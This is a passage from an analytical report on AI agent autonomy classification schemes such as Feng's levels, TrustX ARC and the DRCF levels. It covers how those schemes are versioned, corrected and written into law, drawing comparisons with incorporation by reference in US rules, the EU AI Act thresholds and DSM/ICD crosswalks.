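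One of ARC's worked examples, an agent that makes purchases and payments, scores only 1 for its authority to act, although the rubric reserves a 1 for agents that read or advise and assigns a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The scores are only illustrative, and the institute could easily correct this one.

Suppose a company copies the example and puts all its payments agents in Tier 2. Its purchasing rules require the Tier 2 controls, such as a kill switch, but not the outside validation that ARC recommends for Tier 3. Its lawyers write "Tier 2" into three-year contracts with vendors. Its software stores the tier and discards the twelve scores. Its annual report counts the agents in each tier. Vendors learn which answers lead to Tier 3 and design products that stay just below it. A regulator then cites the tiers in a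 rule because it wants a definition that companies already use.

Correcting the score now means reassessing every payments agent, renegotiating contracts, restating the annual figures and amending the rule. Vendors may also have to redesign products. No single organisation can do all of this, and several would lose money from it. If the company had stored the twelve scores and the facts behind them, its software could have recalculated the tiers and saved some of this work, but the contracts would still need renegotiating.

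ARC depends on Feng's levels, though not heavily so far. In its seven worked examples, removing the autonomy level would not change any agent's tier, because both Level 5 agents also score 3 on other properties. The level would matter if an assessor placed an agent at Level 5 and it scored no 3s on other properties. If Feng and colleagues then moved the boundary between Levels 4 and 5, that agent could drop to Tier 2 and no longer need outside validation.

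Others have built on Feng's scale. Staufer and colleagues used it to rate 30 products, ExxonMobil adapted it, and four British regulators cited it when they described five levels of their own. Those regulators, which cover competition, financial services, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) warns readers not to treat it as an indication of current or future policy. The law firm Ashurst nevertheless told clients that the paper's taxonomy "matters". Companies may start preparing for a set of levels long before any regulator adopts it.

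### How laws take in a revision

Suppose a law requires an outside test for every "Level 4" agent and takes the definition from a scale that researchers published in 2026. In 2028 the researchers move the boundary, and agents that ask for approval only before payments drop to Level 3. Whether those agents still need the test depends on how the law refers to the scale.

American federal agencies often use *incorporation by reference*, which lets them meet their duty to publish a rule by referring to material already published elsewhere (Office of the Federal Register, 2023). The reference covers only the approved edition, not later revisions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). Its wording must be precise and complete, and must identify the material's title, date and edition (eCFR, *What is the proper language of incorporation?*).

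Under an American rule of this kind, the 2026 boundary would stay in force until the agency amended the rule, usually after asking for public comment. Companies would know what the law required, and the researchers couldn't change anyone's legal duties by editing a paper. But an engineer using the new edition would call an agent Level 3 while the company's lawyer correctly called it Level 4. Outdated references were already a concern in 1979, when the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* introduced procedures that agencies had to follow to keep their approvals for referenced material, partly so that the material stayed up to date.

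A law can instead refer to the latest edition, as Canada allows in federal regulations. The new boundary would then take effect as soon as the researchers published it, and the engineer and the lawyer would agree. But the researchers would in effect be making law, perhaps without any duty to consult the people affected, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby them. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by delaying the legal effect of each new edition for six months and letting a regulator block it during that time.

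The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that bring extra safety duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The European Commission can change this threshold by *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects within three months. Either body can extend the deadline by another three months.

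A threshold based on computing power needs this kind of adjustment. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could reach the same ability after two years with a ninth of the computation, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The model would be just as capable but fall below the threshold. The Act partly covers this gap by letting the Commission designate individual models below the threshold. When it does so, the Commission can consider a model's "level of autonomy" and the tools the model can use, but the Act doesn't adopt a particular autonomy scale.

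Delegated acts can change only the non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can therefore update a computing-power threshold much more easily than lawmakers could replace computing power as the basis for the whole regime. If the EU ever put agent levels into law, lawmakers would be wise to leave the list of levels to delegated acts and keep only the rule's purpose in the main text.

A *sunset clause* makes a rule lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This forces a decision but doesn't guarantee a careful look at the evidence. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. In rules for AI agents, lawmakers would also have to decide what applies if nobody acts in time. If a testing duty lapsed, companies that disliked it would benefit from delay. Those companies would want a timely review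 if a stricter default, such as human approval for every payment, replaced the expired rule.

National members of the standards body ISO review each full standard at least every five years and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO published the driving-automation levels in 2021 as a *publicly available specification*, a more provisional type of document that it reviews after three years and normally converts into a full standard or withdraws after six. The specification should therefore reach its limit in 2027, but withdrawing it would not remove the levels from any law that had copied them.

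### Translating between versions

When a classification changes, people need a *crosswalk*, a table that translates the old categories into the new ones. American psychiatrists rely on crosswalks because they diagnose with the DSM, while insurers process claims using codes from the American version of the ICD. The DSM therefore lists an ICD code beside each diagnosis. DSM-5, published in 2013, listed two because the United States was preparing to move from the ninth version of the ICD to the tenth. That move, in October 2015, increased the number of diagnosis codes from roughly 14,000 to nearly 70,000.

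When categories are merged, a crosswalk can convert the old labels to the new one but can't convert the new label back. A clinic could change every old diagnosis of Asperger's disorder to autism spectrum disorder, but someone who saw only the new diagnosis couldn't tell which patients would once have had the Asperger's label. Merging Feng's Levels 3 and 4 would likewise make it impossible to tell which level an agent would have had, unless assessors had kept their notes.

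Splitting a category causes delays instead, because the codes used in records change later than the manual does. DSM-5 separated hoarding disorder from obsessive-compulsive disorder in 2013, but the two shared an ICD code until October 2016. For more than three years, an insurer or researcher who looked only at the codes could not distinguish them. The delay was shorter for prolonged grief disorder, which got its own code in October 2022, about seven months after the APA added it to the manual.

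Crosswalks between agent schemes are even easier to get wrong, because several schemes use the same words for different things. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "operator" is the user of a Level 1 agent. In the DRCF paper, it is an agent at the third of five levels, which completes a limited workflow once a person has authorised it. OpenAI also had a product called Operator, which Feng and colleagues put at Level 2, where the user is a "collaborator". The DRCF paper uses "collaborator" for an agent at its fourth level, which the regulators considered mostly theoretical in March 2026.

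Matching the levels by name would translate the DRCF's third level as Feng's Level 1, but an agent that handles a workflow from start to finish is much closer to Feng's Level 3 or 4. A useful crosswalk has to compare the definitions and mark any level that has no equivalent. It should also include a few real agents rated under both schemes, so readers can check the translation.

### The case for leaving levels alone

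Even with a good crosswalk, changing a classification can break the series of figures that people use to spot trends. When the United States moved to the tenth version of the ICD for causes of death, the National Center for Health Statistics coded a large sample of deaths from 1996 under both the old and the new rules. The new rules attributed about 55% more deaths to Alzheimer's disease and about 30% fewer to influenza and pneumonia. Without that comparison, officials could have mistaken the change in coding for a real change in how many people were dying of these diseases.

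Regulators would have the same trouble if the share of agents at Level 4 or above rose from 20% to 35% in a year when the definition also changed. They could rate a sample under both definitions, as the statisticians did, but they would not have the resources to do so every few months.

Zheng and colleagues make stability one of the ExxonMobil scheme's three principles. Levels that depend on particular models, benchmarks or software designs can quickly become obsolete, so they recommend defining levels by observable behaviour and by who has authority to decide. ExxonMobil had already used its broader AI review process for two years, with questionnaires, trained advisers and a dashboard for tracking projects. Each time the company redefined its levels, it would have to retrain the advisers and recheck the projects.

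The two scales would probably become outdated at different rates. The permission scale depends on what people approve, which will still make sense when models are better. The capability scale separates levels partly by how well an agent reasons, plans and coordinates tools. It gives "advanced AI coding agents" as an example of C4, but what counts as advanced could change within a year.

Frequent revision also gives companies a reason to delay compliance. Suppose an outside test costs $300,000 and a company thinks there is a 50% chance that regulators will drop the requirement at their next review in three months. Waiting saves the company $150,000 on average, so it comes out ahead if the penalty for being three months late is smaller than that. Regulators can weaken this incentive by reviewing the rule less often and enforcing the existing duty until a new one takes effect.

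These are good reasons to change definitions on a known schedule and to publish an explanation of each change. They don't justify keeping a boundary that puts dangerous agents in the wrong category, because consistent ratings have little value if they are wrong. A scheme could have a fixed review every year or two and an emergency procedure for errors that leave people without protection.

### Rules that don't mention levels

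British regulators have so far applied existing law to agents without relying on numbered levels. On 30 October 2026, the four regulators that described five levels in March issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The DRCF (2026) then wrote to ministers on 16 November about what the regulators expect of firms that sell such agents.

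Britain's competition authority had already said in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that a business is responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, Zweifel-Keegan similarly argues in *A view from DC* that a company's liability under consumer protection law extends to the actions of its agents. These duties can stay the same when researchers change the definition of a level.

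Rules about actions have boundaries too. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the British financial regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some products may need authorisation from the start, while others may need it later as they change. If an agent that only compares loans gained the ability to apply for one, its developer would have to check whether it was now arranging borrowing. The agent's autonomy level could stay the same if a person still approved each step.

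Existing law also leaves hard cases unresolved. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that the data protection regulator is raising some limits of current law with the government and has asked for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agents. A company that knows it is responsible for an agent still has to decide how closely to supervise it. The DRCF paper calls for clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a human, so someone still has to set them, though each company can set them for specific actions.

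### Permissions that expire

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, the security specialist Zeltser (2026) offers companies a way to record those decisions. Each row covers one security workflow and states how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, and what harm remains possible. The last column lists events that reopen the decision and the date the row expires.

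One of his examples is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. It can safely read every message, but it could permanently delete a legitimate one by mistake. The company might let the agent read freely, require approval before it deletes anything, and set the row to expire in three months. If the vendor changed how approvals worked before then, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, the company would still have to reconsider the permission by the expiry date, even if nobody had noticed the change.

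An expiry date works like a small sunset clause, and it too can be renewed without much scrutiny. A company with 40 rows that expire every three months would have 160 decisions to make each year, and a busy manager might renew all 40 rows in one afternoon. The company could let low-risk rows last a year and require fresh evidence, such as the number of wrong deletions, to renew the risky ones. It also needs to decide what happens to an agent whose row has expired. The safest choice is usually for the agent to go back to asking for approval.

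Zeltser's autonomy levels, which he adapted from SAE's, don't expire when the permission rows do. If a level's definition were wrong, the company could renew every permission on time and repeat the mistake with each renewal.

### What the agent schemes provide for

The table compares what five schemes provide for correcting their own levels. "None apparent" means the scheme's main published document doesn't seem to include the item.

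| | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | TrustX ARC | DRCF | Zeltser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Three academics | ExxonMobil staff | Responsible AI Institute | Four UK regulators | One specialist |
| Version numbers | None apparent | None apparent | Planned | None apparent | None apparent |
| Review date for the levels | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
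| Route for corrections | None apparent | None apparent | Informal feedback | General contact details | None apparent |
| Borderline cases | Compares Levels 3 and 4 on one task | Two company systems | Seven sample profiles | Simple examples only | Phishing agent, for permissions |
| Evidence that would force a change | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None for levels; triggers for permissions |
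| What depends on it | TrustX, ExxonMobil, the AI Agent Index and the DRCF paper | ExxonMobil's reviews | Recommended controls | Law firm's advice to clients | No outside use apparent |

Several of these schemes account for changes in the agent but not for mistakes in the levels themselves. Feng's certificates need renewal when an agent changes, ARC tells users to reassess the agent, and Zeltser's rows expire. In each case, someone rates the agent again on the same scale.

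More has been built on Feng's scale than on the others, but it has no apparent procedure for revision. That was normal for an academic paper when nobody relied on it. Now its three creators would have to tell at least four other groups about any revision, and each group could adopt it at a different time or not at all. By contrast, SAE has a committee for its driving levels, the APA accepts proposals for changes to the DSM year-round, and Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy.

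As long as the DRCF's levels remain part of a discussion paper, the omissions matter less for them than for ARC, which the institute hopes companies will use to approve purchases and deployments. The institute also intends to keep changing ARC, which is an interactive website. Until it adds the planned versioning, two companies could score the same agent six months apart under different rules and both record "Tier 2".

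Besides the payments agent, the institute already has a redundant test in ARC to correct. ARC uses the average of an agent's twelve scores to help separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but a Tier 1 agent must score 1 on every property, so its average is always exactly 1 and the averaging never changes the result. A reader who noticed this could send feedback but would not know who decides on a correction, how soon, or whether companies that had already used the tool would be told.

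Adding version numbers would be the easiest improvement to all five schemes. A contract could then refer to "Level 4, version 1.2", and if the definition later changed, both sides could still look up what they had agreed to.
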